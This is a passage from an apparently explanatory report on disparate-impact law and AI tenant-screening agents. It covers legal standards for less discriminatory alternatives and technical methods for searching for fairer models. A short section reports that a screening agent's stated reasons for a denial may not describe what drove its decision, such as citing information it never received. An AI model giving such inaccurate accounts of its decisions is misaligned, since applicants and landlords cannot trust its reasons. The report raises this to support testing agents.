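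Colón-Bermúdez (2025), in *Tenant Screening Practices Can Unnecessarily Prevent Voucher Holders from Renting*, summarizes a study that applied the criteria in 1,227 landlords' screening documents to survey data on renters. About 10% of renters with subsidies would probably have faced a denial or an extra hurdle, most often because of a minimum credit score. The study estimated the credit scores and did not observe actual denials. A rule that tenants must have $800 a month left after rent and debts would count against 28.4% of renters with vouchers, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition. That rule is especially hard to defend as a measure of whether someone can pay the rent, since a voucher lowers the tenant's rent, but a tenant with a very low income may still not have $800 left.

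### A charge without a conviction

A dismissed criminal charge is weaker evidence than a conviction, because the person may not have committed the crime. Warren counted only convictions, so the study doesn't directly support rejecting people over charges. Suppose a theft conviction raises the risk of a bad tenancy by six points, and half the people with dismissed theft charges committed the theft. If the other half are ordinary applicants, a dismissed charge would raise the risk by about three points on average. A landlord would need data on thousands of tenants to detect an effect that small, and would then have to explain why it justified a denial.

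A pending charge is different because the case could still end in a conviction or jail, which might interrupt the rent. The landlord has a real interest in avoiding that, but would need evidence of how often it happens to tenants with similar charges. The landlord could also consider the applicant's circumstances. Mikhail Arroyo's shoplifting charge dated from before his disabling injury, so whatever it once suggested about future thefts no longer applied. A filter that reports "Record(s) Found" can't take that into account, but an agent could if it asked about the applicant's circumstances and the vendor had tested how it used the answers.

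Screening companies may lawfully report recent charges, but that doesn't make it necessary to reject someone over one. HUD's 2016 guidance on arrests may no longer help a plaintiff, because HUD has since revoked some of its fair housing guidance and, in November 2025, substantially changed its instructions on criminal screening in public and assisted housing, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A landlord should check which guidance still applies, but the rule requires evidence either way.

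### The reasons an agent gives

A screening agent built on a language model can write a sensible explanation for every denial, such as "income too irregular to support the rent". These explanations have two weaknesses if a landlord offers them as its justification.

An agent's explanation may not describe what led to its decision. The loan experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and those in *Biases in the Blind Spot* showed that a model may cite information it never received or leave out a trait that affected its answer.

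A vendor can test an agent's stated reason for a denial by changing the fact it refers to. Suppose an agent gives low income as the reason for 200 denials. The vendor raises the income in each file above the landlord's minimum, changes nothing else, and runs the agent again. If the agent approves 120 of the applicants, income probably mattered in most of those cases. In the other 80, something else was enough to cause a denial. Some of those applicants may fail a second rule that the agent should have mentioned, while others may have been given a reason that had little to do with the outcome. The vendor should also rerun the original files, because a few decisions will change by chance.

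Even an accurate explanation doesn't show that the reason is a good one. If an agent truthfully says that it rejected a barber because of irregular deposits, the landlord still has to prove that tenants with irregular deposits miss more rent. The landlord could group past denials by stated reason, find accepted tenants with the same feature in their files, and compare their payments with those of other tenants. If a reason always led to denial, there would be no such tenants, and the landlord would need one of the methods for missing outcomes.

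## What the law accepts as a less discriminatory alternative

A landlord that proves its screening agent is necessary can still lose at step three if the applicant shows that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Courts and agencies have worded this requirement in several ways, and the wording can decide a case.

### One alternative under several standards

Suppose an agent screens 8,000 white applicants and 2,000 Black applicants. It approves 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants, 7,600 people in all, and 800 of them later miss rent. Each of the 800 is a missed default, meaning a tenant whom the agent approved and who then failed to pay. The plaintiff's expert proposes a version that also approves 7,600 people, but takes 78% of the white applicants and 68% of the Black applicants. The gap halves, from 20 points to 10, and missed defaults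 rise by 1%, to 808. (The figures are invented.)

Under HUD's current rule, the plaintiff has to prove that the landlord's interests "could be served" by a less discriminatory practice. The expert's version would very likely qualify, because 89.4% of tenants pay reliably under it instead of 89.5%. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) recounts that HUD refused in 2013 to require an "equally effective" alternative, partly because the Fair Housing Act covers many practices that are hard to quantify. That reason applies better to a zoning rule than to a scoring agent, because a landlord can count the defaults the agent missed.

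HUD's 2020 rule, which never took effect, would have required an alternative to be equally effective and to impose no materially greater costs. Read literally, "equally effective" excludes the expert's version, because 808 tenants would miss rent instead of 800. The plaintiff could reply that the difference may be due to chance. The new version replaces at least 160 white tenants with the same number of Black tenants. If 20 of those white tenants and 28 of those Black tenants miss rent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. But the landlord never rented to those Black tenants, so the 28 is an estimate, and the plaintiff has the burden of proof at step three.

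The cost requirement would be easier to meet. If each missed default costs $2,500, the expert's version costs the landlord $20,000 a year, about 0.015% of its income if the average rent is $1,500 a month. Few judges would call that material. If "1%" meant one percentage point instead, there would be 76 more missed defaults, at a cost of $190,000, and the parties could reasonably dispute whether that was material. An expert who reports a 1% loss should say whether it is relative or in percentage points.

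In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2015), the majority described an available alternative that has less disparate impact and "serves the [entity's] legitimate needs". It took the phrase from an employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2009). But *Ricci* also describes the alternative as "equally valid", so plaintiffs and employers can both quote the opinion to support their positions.

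| Standard | Where it comes from | Does the expert's version qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Interests "could be served" | HUD's current rule | Very likely |
| Serves "legitimate needs" | *Ricci* and *Inclusive Communities* | Probably |
| Comparably effective | EEOC guidance on employment | Probably |
| Equally effective | Some lower courts in employment cases | Not if read literally |
| Equally effective, without materially greater costs | HUD's 2020 rule | Not if read literally, although the cost is small |

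The confusion began in employment law. In 1988 Justice O'Connor suggested that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters, but a majority of the Court did not join her opinion. A majority adopted her view in *Wards Cove* on June 5, 1989. Congress rejected that decision in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", but did not say what that law was. Black and colleagues reasonably infer that an alternative need not perform identically and that some added cost does not rule it out.

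How much an alternative can cost and still qualify is unclear. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), the Fourth Circuit held that an employer could not justify a discriminatory practice merely because replacing it would involve administrative expense. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), however, the First Circuit rejected an expensive alternative that might not have reduced the disparity. Federal regulators have sometimes expected companies to give up income. When the CFPB challenged Honda's and Toyota's finance companies for letting car dealers mark up interest rates, it identified three alternative policies that would each have reduced the lenders' revenue.

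HUD now proposes to leave such questions to the courts, so a landlord that rejects an alternative because of a small loss can't count on any one of these standards.

### Why speculative alternatives fail

To win at step three, a plaintiff needs evidence that a particular alternative would reduce the disparity and still serve the landlord's purpose. Saying that a fairer agent must be possible is not enough. *Ricci* contains three examples of proposals that lacked such evidence.

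In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion to captain and lieutenant. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates. The city could not have considered any Black candidate for the open posts. It discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed sued the city for disparate treatment. The city argued that it could have been held liable for using the results because less discriminatory alternatives existed, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three alternatives it offered.

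- The city could have weighted the written and oral exams 30/70 instead of 60/40, which would have brought three Black candidates into consideration. But it had no evidence that this would identify good officers equally well.
- It could have rounded scores to whole numbers, so that more candidates tied. The Court held that doing this after seeing the results, to raise minority scores, would violate a ban on adjusting employment test scores by race.
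- It could have used an assessment center, where candidates act out typical tasks. The evidence was a few remarks by a consultant who had not studied the exams in detail and sold competing ones. Another witness said a center would take years to develop.

The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable, a standard that does not apply to an ordinary plaintiff at step three. Still, a plaintiff who proposes "a less biased model" would offer no more than the consultant did. In the invented Carter case, the expert reran the same 2,000 applications with a longer deadline and accepted bank deposits in place of missing pay records. The rerun gives a court a specific practice, a smaller disparity, and a cost to weigh. The landlord can also adopt these changes at once, unlike an alternative that depends on data nobody has collected.

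### Why plaintiffs struggle to find one

Carter's expert could do this only because the landlord had handed over its applications. Cen and colleagues describe a hypothetical plaintiff who challenges a more complex model. Training a rival model takes too much computing power, so the plaintiff asks for the training data. The developer objects that the data contain trade secrets and private information, and the judge agrees. The plaintiff then asks to use the model itself as a starting point, and the judge refuses, again because of trade secrets. Methods that work without the model or its data tend to need simple inputs, such as a few categories, and fail on free text or video. A plaintiff who has sued only the landlord may find it even harder to get anything from the vendor.

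Cen and colleagues propose proving that a less discriminatory model exists without building it. The plaintiff would train as few as seven small models and use them to estimate the lowest disparity that a large model could achieve at a given level of performance. This would still require test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data. A judge could also decide that such an estimate is not "another practice", because the landlord can't use it to screen applicants.

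For many tenant-screening agents, a plaintiff may not need to train a model. If the disparity comes from a deadline or from counting dismissed eviction cases, the expert only needs to change that setting and rerun old applications. A court could order the vendor to run the agent on its own computers under the expert's instructions, which would reveal much less than handing over the model and so weaken the trade-secret objection. The plaintiff would still have to overcome the evidence from step two and pay the expert.

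### The argument for a duty to search

Black and colleagues think plaintiffs should not have to do this work alone. They argue that a company should have to search for alternatives before it uses a model, and they build the argument on five claims:

1. For most prediction tasks, many models are about equally accurate.
2. Some of those models produce smaller disparities than others.
3. The developer can find such a model at a reasonable cost.
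4. A plaintiff usually can't.
5. A model isn't "necessary" if an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity is available.

They conclude that a defendant who tries to justify a model at step two should have to show that it made a reasonable search.

Equally accurate models can produce different disparities because they make different mistakes. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply, and 400 in each group would pay reliably. Suppose also that two versions of an agent each decide 80% of the applications correctly.

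| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable white applicants denied | 20 | 70 |
| Reliable Black applicants denied | 120 | 70 |
| Unreliable white applicants approved | 40 | 30 |
| Unreliable Black applicants approved | 20 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 200 |
| White approval rate | 84% | 72% |
| Black approval rate | 60% | 72% |

Both versions also produce 60 missed defaults, so the landlord loses nothing by choosing version B. But the arithmetic doesn't prove that anyone could build version B from real data. Black and colleagues claim only that a developer who looks can almost certainly find some improvement. If a model makes few mistakes, there are few to redistribute, and nobody knows in advance which change will help.

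One real example is Upstart, an online lender that voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then varied the model's inputs and training settings and found several versions with smaller disparities. The monitor considered these versions comparable to Upstart's model because their performance fell within the range of uncertainty around that model's measured performance. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy.

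The work took most of two years even though Upstart cooperated, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. This is good evidence that alternatives exist and that outsiders have trouble finding them in time. It is weaker evidence that a search takes little effort, although Upstart itself could have started earlier and with better access. The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether two models perform equally well, which would be the central dispute in many lawsuits.

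Black and colleagues note that developers already compare many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so adding a measure of disparity to an automated comparison would take little extra work. They would expect more effort where the disparity is larger, and they would not let a company use the money it had already spent on a flawed model as an excuse. The company would need a way to collect or estimate applicants' race, measure disparities before and after release, search for alternatives, and decide when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching.

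### Objections to the duty

The most serious objection to requiring defendants to search for alternatives at step two is legal. Since 1991, the employment statute has required the plaintiff to demonstrate an alternative, and HUD's rule does the same for housing. A duty to search would move part of that burden to the defendant. Black and colleagues reply that their proposal leaves step three unchanged, so a plaintiff could still offer an alternative that a reasonable search had missed. They also show that courts have often considered alternatives at step two. *Lorillard* required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and in 1977 the Third Circuit imposed a similar burden on housing defendants in *Resident Advisory Board v. Rizzo*. In 2006, long after Congress amended the employment statute, the Eighth Circuit treated the lack of an alternative as part of an employer's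 defense.

That history makes the proposal respectable, but *Inclusive Communities* is a problem for it. Summarizing the employment cases, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that before rejecting a business justification, a court "must determine that a plaintiff has shown" an available alternative. A plaintiff could call this a passing remark, since the Court had declined to decide who bears which burden under the Fair Housing Act, but few trial judges would ignore it. A landlord could also use it to resist any attempt to revive *Rizzo* if HUD repeals its rule.

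Black and colleagues acknowledge that HUD would probably have to amend its rule to create the duty. HUD is moving in the opposite direction, so state legislatures and agencies are more likely to create it. When *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm? (2024)* appeared, several federal and state regulators had already told companies to search for alternatives, but such statements can change under a new administration.

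Another objection is that a defendant can't prove a negative. HUD gave this reason in 2013 for making plaintiffs prove that an alternative exists. It is a good argument against *Rizzo*, which required defendants to show that no alternative would work. It is weaker against a duty to search, because a vendor can document which versions it tried, what it measured, and why it stopped.

The current rule also discourages vendors from looking for less discriminatory versions, because finding one and rejecting it creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Under a duty to search, a vendor that never looked would lose at step two. Small landlords could not conduct such a search themselves, so in practice they would depend on the vendor's records and on tests of the few settings they control.

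A company could also avoid the duty by defining performance so narrowly that no alternative qualifies. Black and colleagues would require the company to justify its definition as part of proving necessity. Otherwise, the landlord in the opening example could set the standard at exactly 800 missed defaults and reject every version that missed 801.

### Whether a search by race is disparate treatment

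To search for an alternative, a vendor compares approval rates by race and then chooses a version partly because of what it finds. One could argue that this is disparate treatment, and *Ricci* provides the strongest support. The trial court had seen no racial discrimination in New Haven's decision, because the city discarded everyone's results and promoted nobody. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the city had acted because the higher-scoring candidates were white and that its wish to avoid a disparate-impact suit did not excuse this. In the opening example, a vendor that switches to the expert's version also acts because of a racial disparity, and 160 fewer white applicants get an apartment.

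But the Court distinguished between designing a test and throwing out its results. It said the employment statute does not prohibit an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". New Haven's firefighters had spent time and money preparing for an exam whose rules they knew, and the city changed its mind after seeing who had passed. A vendor that compares versions of a screening agent on old applications does not change anyone's result. Nobody has applied under any of the versions yet, so no applicant has a legitimate expectation that the vendor will choose a particular one.

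*Inclusive Communities* also supports arguments on both sides. The majority warned against reading the Act so broadly that it would "inject racial considerations into every housing decision", and a vendor that checks each version's results by race comes closer to that than one that never checks. But the Court favored race-neutral remedies, and extending a seven-day limit to fourteen days for everyone is race-neutral, even if someone chose the change after measuring a racial gap. The Court added that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a housing authority's efforts from the start, although it was writing about inner-city problems, not software.

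HUD argued in its August 2026 notice that requiring organizations to look for disparities pushes them toward racial balancing. The Office of Legal Counsel had made a similar argument about employment. HUD said the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids such balancing unless it passes the courts' strictest test. It relied on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions.

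HUD is right that a nervous landlord might aim for equal approval rates because they look safe, even if the law doesn't require them. But HUD made this argument about recipients of federal funds under Title VI, and it treated measuring a disparity as the first step toward balancing. At step three, landlords have to adopt an alternative only if it serves their legitimate interests. A vendor that considers only versions with about the same number of missed defaults will often stop well short of equal approval rates.

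Black and colleagues answer the objection by separating the choice of a model from decisions about applicants. In the college case, an applicant's race could affect whether that applicant was admitted. A developer comparing models makes no race-based decision about any individual, and the chosen model doesn't need anyone's race as an input. They also note that the Equal Protection Clause does not apply directly to private companies. It does apply to public housing authorities, so they would face the constitutional question more directly than private landlords would.

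This distinction is useful but can't carry the whole argument, since New Haven also made one decision for everyone and still lost. It is much stronger when the vendor makes its choice before release and the candidate versions perform about equally well. The ways a vendor might use race carry different risks:

| What the vendor does | What race affects | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Counts approvals by race | No decision | Little risk of disparate treatment |
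| Before release, chooses among similarly accurate versions that ignore race | Which version it sells | Probably lawful, but unsettled |
| Trains a model to equalize approval rates | The model's own rules | Uncertain; Black and colleagues acknowledge legal concerns |
| Sees who failed, then reruns pending applications on a new version | Results that applicants already have | Close to *Ricci* |
| Sets a separate cut-off for each race | Individual decisions | Disparate treatment |

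Updating an agent already in use falls between the second and fourth rows. Applying the new version only to later applications and leaving existing results alone would be safer. A vendor could also set its selection rule in advance, such as choosing the version with the smallest disparity among those with no more than 1% more missed defaults. Repeatedly changing the model until 70% of Black applicants passed would look much more like a quota.

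Even if a court treated the choice of a version as race-based, the vendor might have a defense under *Ricci*, which allows an employer to make such a choice if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court said that a statistical disparity alone is not enough, but that evidence of an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative could be enough. A careful search for alternatives produces that kind of evidence. The vendor in the opening example would find this defense harder to establish, because its alternative performs slightly worse.

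No court appears to have decided whether choosing a screening model for its smaller racial disparity is disparate treatment under the Fair Housing Act. *Ricci* interpreted the employment statute, and courts may or may not apply its rules to housing. The Supreme Court also declined to say whether a legitimate fear of disparate-impact liability could ever justify race-based action under the Constitution, so a strong basis in evidence might protect a public housing authority from a statutory claim but not from one under the Equal Protection Clause.

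## How to search for a less discriminatory alternative

To search for a less discriminatory alternative, a vendor makes many versions of its agent, measures how well each one predicts and how large a disparity it produces, and picks one by a rule it set beforehand. Lenders have done this for years with statistical models that they can retrain. A vendor that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, so the vendor has to search the settings around the model.

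### The accuracy-disparity frontier

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them would default on the rent if accepted, and three versions of an agent each approve 700 people. An agent catches a default when it denies someone who would have defaulted. (The figures are invented.)

| Version | Adverse impact ratio | Defaults caught | Defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.74 | 70 | 30 |
| X | 0.83 | 69 | 31 |
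| Y | 0.90 | 61 | 39 |

A version is on the accuracy-disparity frontier if any other available version that does better on one measure does worse on the other. If these three are the only versions available, all of them are on the frontier. A fourth version with a ratio of 0.80 and 66 defaults caught would not be on it, because X does better on both measures.

Moving from the baseline to X raises the ratio by 0.09 and adds one missed default per 1,000 applicants. Moving from X to Y raises it by another 0.07 and adds eight more. At $2,500 per missed default, X costs the landlord $2,500 more than the baseline for every 1,000 applicants, and Y costs $22,500 more. X is an easy choice, but whether to choose Y depends on how much loss a landlord is legally expected to bear.

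The comparison has to hold the approval rate fixed, because approving more people usually raises the ratio by itself. An agent that approved everyone would have a ratio of 1 and catch no defaults.

These figures are also only estimates. Suppose the baseline catches 17 defaults that Y misses, and Y catches eight that the baseline misses. Then z is 9/√25, or 1.8, which is just short of statistical significance. A vendor with records of only 100 defaults can't be sure that Y predicts worse.

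### Retraining and keeping the best candidate

A vendor that can retrain its model splits its past applications into training, evaluation, and holdout data. It trains several candidate models on the training data, varying the random seed (the number that determines a training run's random choices), the sample of training applications, or settings such as the number of splits allowed in a decision tree. It compares the candidates on the evaluation data, discards those that predict too poorly, and keeps the one with the smallest disparity among the rest. It then checks that model on the holdout data.

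Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas tried a simple form of this search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They used two public datasets, Adult, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit, where it is to predict who is creditworthy. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, randomly sampled up to 100 of them, and picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on the evaluation data. They then measured that version on separate test data, and repeated the sampling, selection and measurement 2,000 times.

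The table compares the chosen version with the average candidate version on the Adult dataset. Utility is the share of qualified people the model selects, minus a weighted share of the unqualified people it selects.

| Model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility | Choice had the smallest gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% of the time |
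| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | Training sample | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

With the random forest, the search both reduced the gap and improved utility. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with a tiny initial gap, the search made no significant difference. The chosen version had the smallest gap on test data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random pick from 100 candidates would.

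A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject versions that later turn out to have smaller disparities. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing companies for having considered and rejected such a version may be a mistake. If courts agreed, vendors that kept the evaluation results behind each rejection would have less reason to fear that a search creates evidence against them.

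### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose 200 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the vendor measures each gap with independent random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. (About 1,100 applicants in each group would give that much error at approval rates of 70% and 60%.) On average, the lowest of the 200 measurements will be about 2.75 standard deviations below the true value. The model with the lowest measured gap will therefore appear to have a gap of 10 − 2.75 × 2, or about 4.5 points, and the vendor would wrongly conclude that choosing it had more than halved the disparity.

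| Models compared | Apparent gap of the best | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 5.5 points | 10 points |
| 200 | 4.5 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 10 points |

If the vendor measures the winner again on fresh holdout data, the gap will on average return to 10 points.

The error is usually smaller in practice because the vendor measures every model on the same applicants, so the models have some of their sampling error in common. If three-quarters of the variance in that sampling error is common to all 200 models, the best one will appear to have a gap of about 7.3 points.

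Real candidates also differ in their true gaps. If those gaps average 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, the same as that of the independent measurement error, the one that looks best out of 200 will have a measured gap of about 2.2 points and a true gap of about 6.1. The search has found a smaller true gap, but half of the apparent improvement will disappear on fresh data.

Holdout data provides an independent test only once. If the vendor dislikes the result, picks another candidate and checks it on the same files, the vendor is using those files to choose a candidate, and they can no longer test it independently. The same problem arises when a plaintiff's expert tries 200 versions and presents the best one, so the landlord's lawyers should ask how many the expert tried.

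### Dropping or replacing inputs

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. Most of those who discussed reducing a disparity said their main method was drop-one analysis. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, records accuracy and disparity, then puts the input back and repeats the process with the next one.

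Dropping one input at a time takes only 30 retrainings for a model with 30 inputs, but it can miss a disparity that comes from two overlapping inputs. Suppose a tenant score uses both eviction filings and debts to former landlords, and mostly the same people have both. If the vendor drops either one, the other still provides most of the same information, so the results change little. Dropping both might help, but there are 435 pairs to try and more than a billion possible combinations of 30 inputs. A thorough search therefore needs an optimization program to choose which combinations to test.

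Replacing an input can preserve more of what the landlord needs to know. A vendor might replace "any eviction filing" with "a judgment for unpaid rent in the past three years". The lender Upstart made this kind of change before its monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, began testing. According to the firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their incoming students' SAT and ACT scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges (which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group) had the same average as other colleges. That adjustment depends on a college's racial makeup, so a landlord who copied it for neighborhoods would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

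### Adding a penalty for disparity

Training normally adjusts a model to make its prediction error, or loss, as small as possible. The developer can add a penalty so that training also reduces the disparity:

total loss = L + λΔ

L = −average of [y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

Δ = |average f in group 1 − average f in group 2|

f is the model's estimate of the probability that an applicant will pay, and y is 1 if the applicant paid and 0 if not. L is small when the model gives high probabilities to people who paid and low ones to people who didn't. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap.

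Suppose one version has a loss of 0.300 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.310 and a gap of 0.10. With λ at 0.05, the totals (loss plus λ times the gap) are 0.310 and 0.315, so training yields the first version. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.340 and 0.330, so training yields the second. The developer can trace the frontier by repeating the training with many values of λ.

This penalty compares average scores, which can be equal even when approval rates differ. Suppose every white applicant gets 0.80, while half the Black applicants get 0.95 and half get 0.65. Both groups average 0.80, but a cut-off of 0.75 approves all the white applicants and only half the Black applicants. The vendor still has to count approvals at the landlord's cut-off.

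The developer needs each applicant's race, or an estimate of it, to train the model but not to run it. Black, Bogen and colleagues found that many lenders avoid such methods for that reason. Upstart has developed a related technique, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and training uses its feedback to reduce them. Upstart planned to use the technique mainly when the adverse impact ratio was below 0.80, citing costs. Relman Colfax did not validate the technique but recommended using it when the ratio was below 0.90, if it worked.

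### Exact optimization

The methods described so far can find a less discriminatory model, but they can't show that none exists. Laufer and colleagues describe a method by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun that can show this for linear models, which add up weighted inputs like a scorecard. It uses a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

If a scorecard has ten inputs, each with a whole-number weight from −5 to 5, there are about 26 billion possible scorecards. The solver divides them into groups and calculates the smallest disparity that any scorecard in a group could have while staying within set limits on wrong approvals and wrong denials. If it has already found a scorecard within those limits that has a smaller disparity, it discards the whole group without checking each member. When no groups remain, the best scorecard it has found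 is provably the best of the 26 billion.

A landlord could use this result to answer a plaintiff who says that a fairer scorecard must exist, but the result holds only for those inputs, that kind of model and that dataset. A decision tree or a scorecard that included rent payment history might do better. The solver's scorecard can also do worse on new applicants, because the solver chose it for its results on past ones.

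*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, proposes comparing different types of model before searching within one type. This first step takes little effort, and experiments by Laufer and colleagues suggest it is worthwhile. On both of their datasets, the random forest had the highest utility and also the largest disparity, so the choice of model type affected both before anyone varied a seed.

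### Why a formula can't define the alternative

A court might want a simple numerical rule. Under one such rule, an alternative would qualify if it predicts at least as well on the data the vendor had before release and produces a smaller gap between groups among the people who applied afterward. The accuracy figure has to come from the older data because nobody knows yet whether the new applicants will pay.

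Laufer and colleagues prove that any rule of this kind fails. As long as no two applicants are identical, someone can write a program that approves exactly those people in the old data who paid, and approves every new applicant. The program is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new applicants, but no landlord could use it.

A judge would reject as absurd a program that had simply memorized its training data, but no clear line separates it from a flexible model that has partly memorized the data. Developers normally detect memorization by testing a model on data held out from training, but in a lawsuit there may be none left. Laufer and colleagues would therefore ask whether the alternative is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory on future applicants. If both models are the same type, a court can compare their measured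 results. If the landlord uses a simple scorecard and the plaintiff offers a complex neural network, the court has to judge whether the network's advantage would hold for future applicants.

A court could get some of the missing holdout data by waiting. The parties could run both versions on the next three months of applications and compare approvals by race, although the rent records would take longer.

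Judging a vendor by newer data may also be unfair. Suppose two versions looked identical before release, the vendor picked one, and later applications show that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that the earlier data is better for judging whether the vendor did anything wrong, while all the data together is better for deciding which version it should use from now on. They leave the choice between those aims to courts.

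### Two limits, and why they are weak

If two groups pay at different rates, even perfect predictions produce a disparity. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply, and 90% of the white applicants and 80% of the Black applicants would pay. An agent with perfect predictions would approve 450 white and 400 Black applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates. The cheapest way to close the gap is to deny 50 white applicants who would pay. The agent would still approve 800 of the 850 applicants who would pay.

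Laufer and colleagues turn this into a general threshold. They measure utility as the share of reliable applicants approved, minus w times the share of unreliable applicants approved, where w is the weight on wrong approvals. An alternative with no gap and at least the same utility exists, in principle, whenever the original model's utility is no higher than:

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, w·n₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

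Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower payment rates, and b₁ and b₂ are those rates. The numbers of people who would and wouldn't pay are n₊ and n₋. When w is 1, the example gives 1 − (500/850) × 0.10, or 0.94. An agent that approves 95% of reliable applicants and 40% of unreliable ones has a utility of only 0.55.

The limit is weak because it affects only models that are more accurate than almost any real one. A plaintiff can therefore use it to rebut a landlord's claim that equal approval rates always reduce accuracy. But the proof assumes knowledge of which applicants will pay, so the plaintiff still needs a less discriminatory model that someone can build.

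The other limit is computing time. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any better alternative exists is NP-hard, even if the vendor knows everything about the population, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem resembles searching a list of positive and negative numbers for some that add up to exactly zero. With 40 kinds of applicant, there are about a trillion ways to choose which kinds to approve.

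This limit is weak too, because only the very best version is hard to find. Laufer and colleagues say that a method can come within any small margin of the best, in time that grows with the cube of the problem's size, though they leave out the proof. If the law ignores trivial improvements, a vendor that gets that close has little to fear. A plaintiff who finds a large improvement has some evidence that the vendor did not search thoroughly. But the method assumes full knowledge of the population, and a vendor has only a sample.

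### Estimating the frontier without the vendor's model

The method that Cen and colleagues propose for plaintiffs, which uses small models to show that a better large one exists, depends on a formula for the frontier:

lowest loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + g(Δ)

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training examples, and g is a curve whose shape depends on three more constants. Because g does not depend on N or D, a larger model or more data should lower the whole frontier without changing its shape.

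The auditor trains small models with the disparity penalty at several values of λ, measures their loss and gap on test data, and fits the formula's seven constants to the best results. The auditor then enters the size of the vendor's model and of its training data into the formula. Suppose the small models reach a loss of 0.42 with a 5-point gap, and the formula predicts a loss of 0.37 with the same gap at the vendor's scale. If the vendor's own model has a loss of 0.38 and a 15-point gap, the vendor could have reduced the gap by 10 points without increasing the loss.

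Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 invented cases, each with 20 measurements. They trained models of several sizes with 100 values of λ, three times each. The fitted curves followed the measured frontiers closely but not perfectly. The researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, so the experiment supports predictions for larger models more strongly than those for larger datasets.

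With only seven small models, a curve with seven constants can pass close to every point even if the formula is wrong, so an auditor would need extra models to check the formula. Several sets of constants also fitted the experiment's data about equally well. Cen and colleagues suggest that an auditor might choose a curve that lies below every measured point, because no model can beat the true frontier. A vendor would reply that a lower curve exaggerates how much its model could improve.

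It is also unclear what D would mean for an agent built on a general language model, which learned mostly from ordinary text rather than rental applications. Cen and colleagues hope the estimate could help persuade a judge to order the vendor to share more data, even if the judge did not accept it as proof that an alternative exists.

### How lenders search

Lenders usually first sort their models by risk and run a full disparate-impact analysis only on the riskiest, such as those that approve loans. A few of the companies in the study by Black, Bogen and colleagues then build thousands of alternative models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original, while others barely search.

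Lenders rarely decide in advance how much accuracy they would give up to reduce a disparity, so modelers and fair-lending staff argue over each case. One interviewee said modelers often claimed that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". AUC measures how well a model predicts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another interviewee asked why a company would refuse to lose 2.5% or 5% of a model's performance to reduce a disparity when it accepts the same loss before retraining the model.

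*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances that recur in practice. An alternative may qualify if it is within one or two percentage points of the baseline, if it is within the baseline's confidence interval, or if it still beats an earlier version of the company's system. Applied to versions X and Y above, these rules disagree:

| Rule | X catches 69% of defaults | Y catches 61% of defaults |
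|---|---|---|
| Within two points of the baseline's 70% | Qualifies | Fails |
| Within the baseline's 95% interval, measured on 50 defaults | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Within the baseline's 95% interval, measured on 1,000 defaults | Qualifies | Fails |
| Better than the previous agent, which caught 58% | Qualifies | Qualifies |

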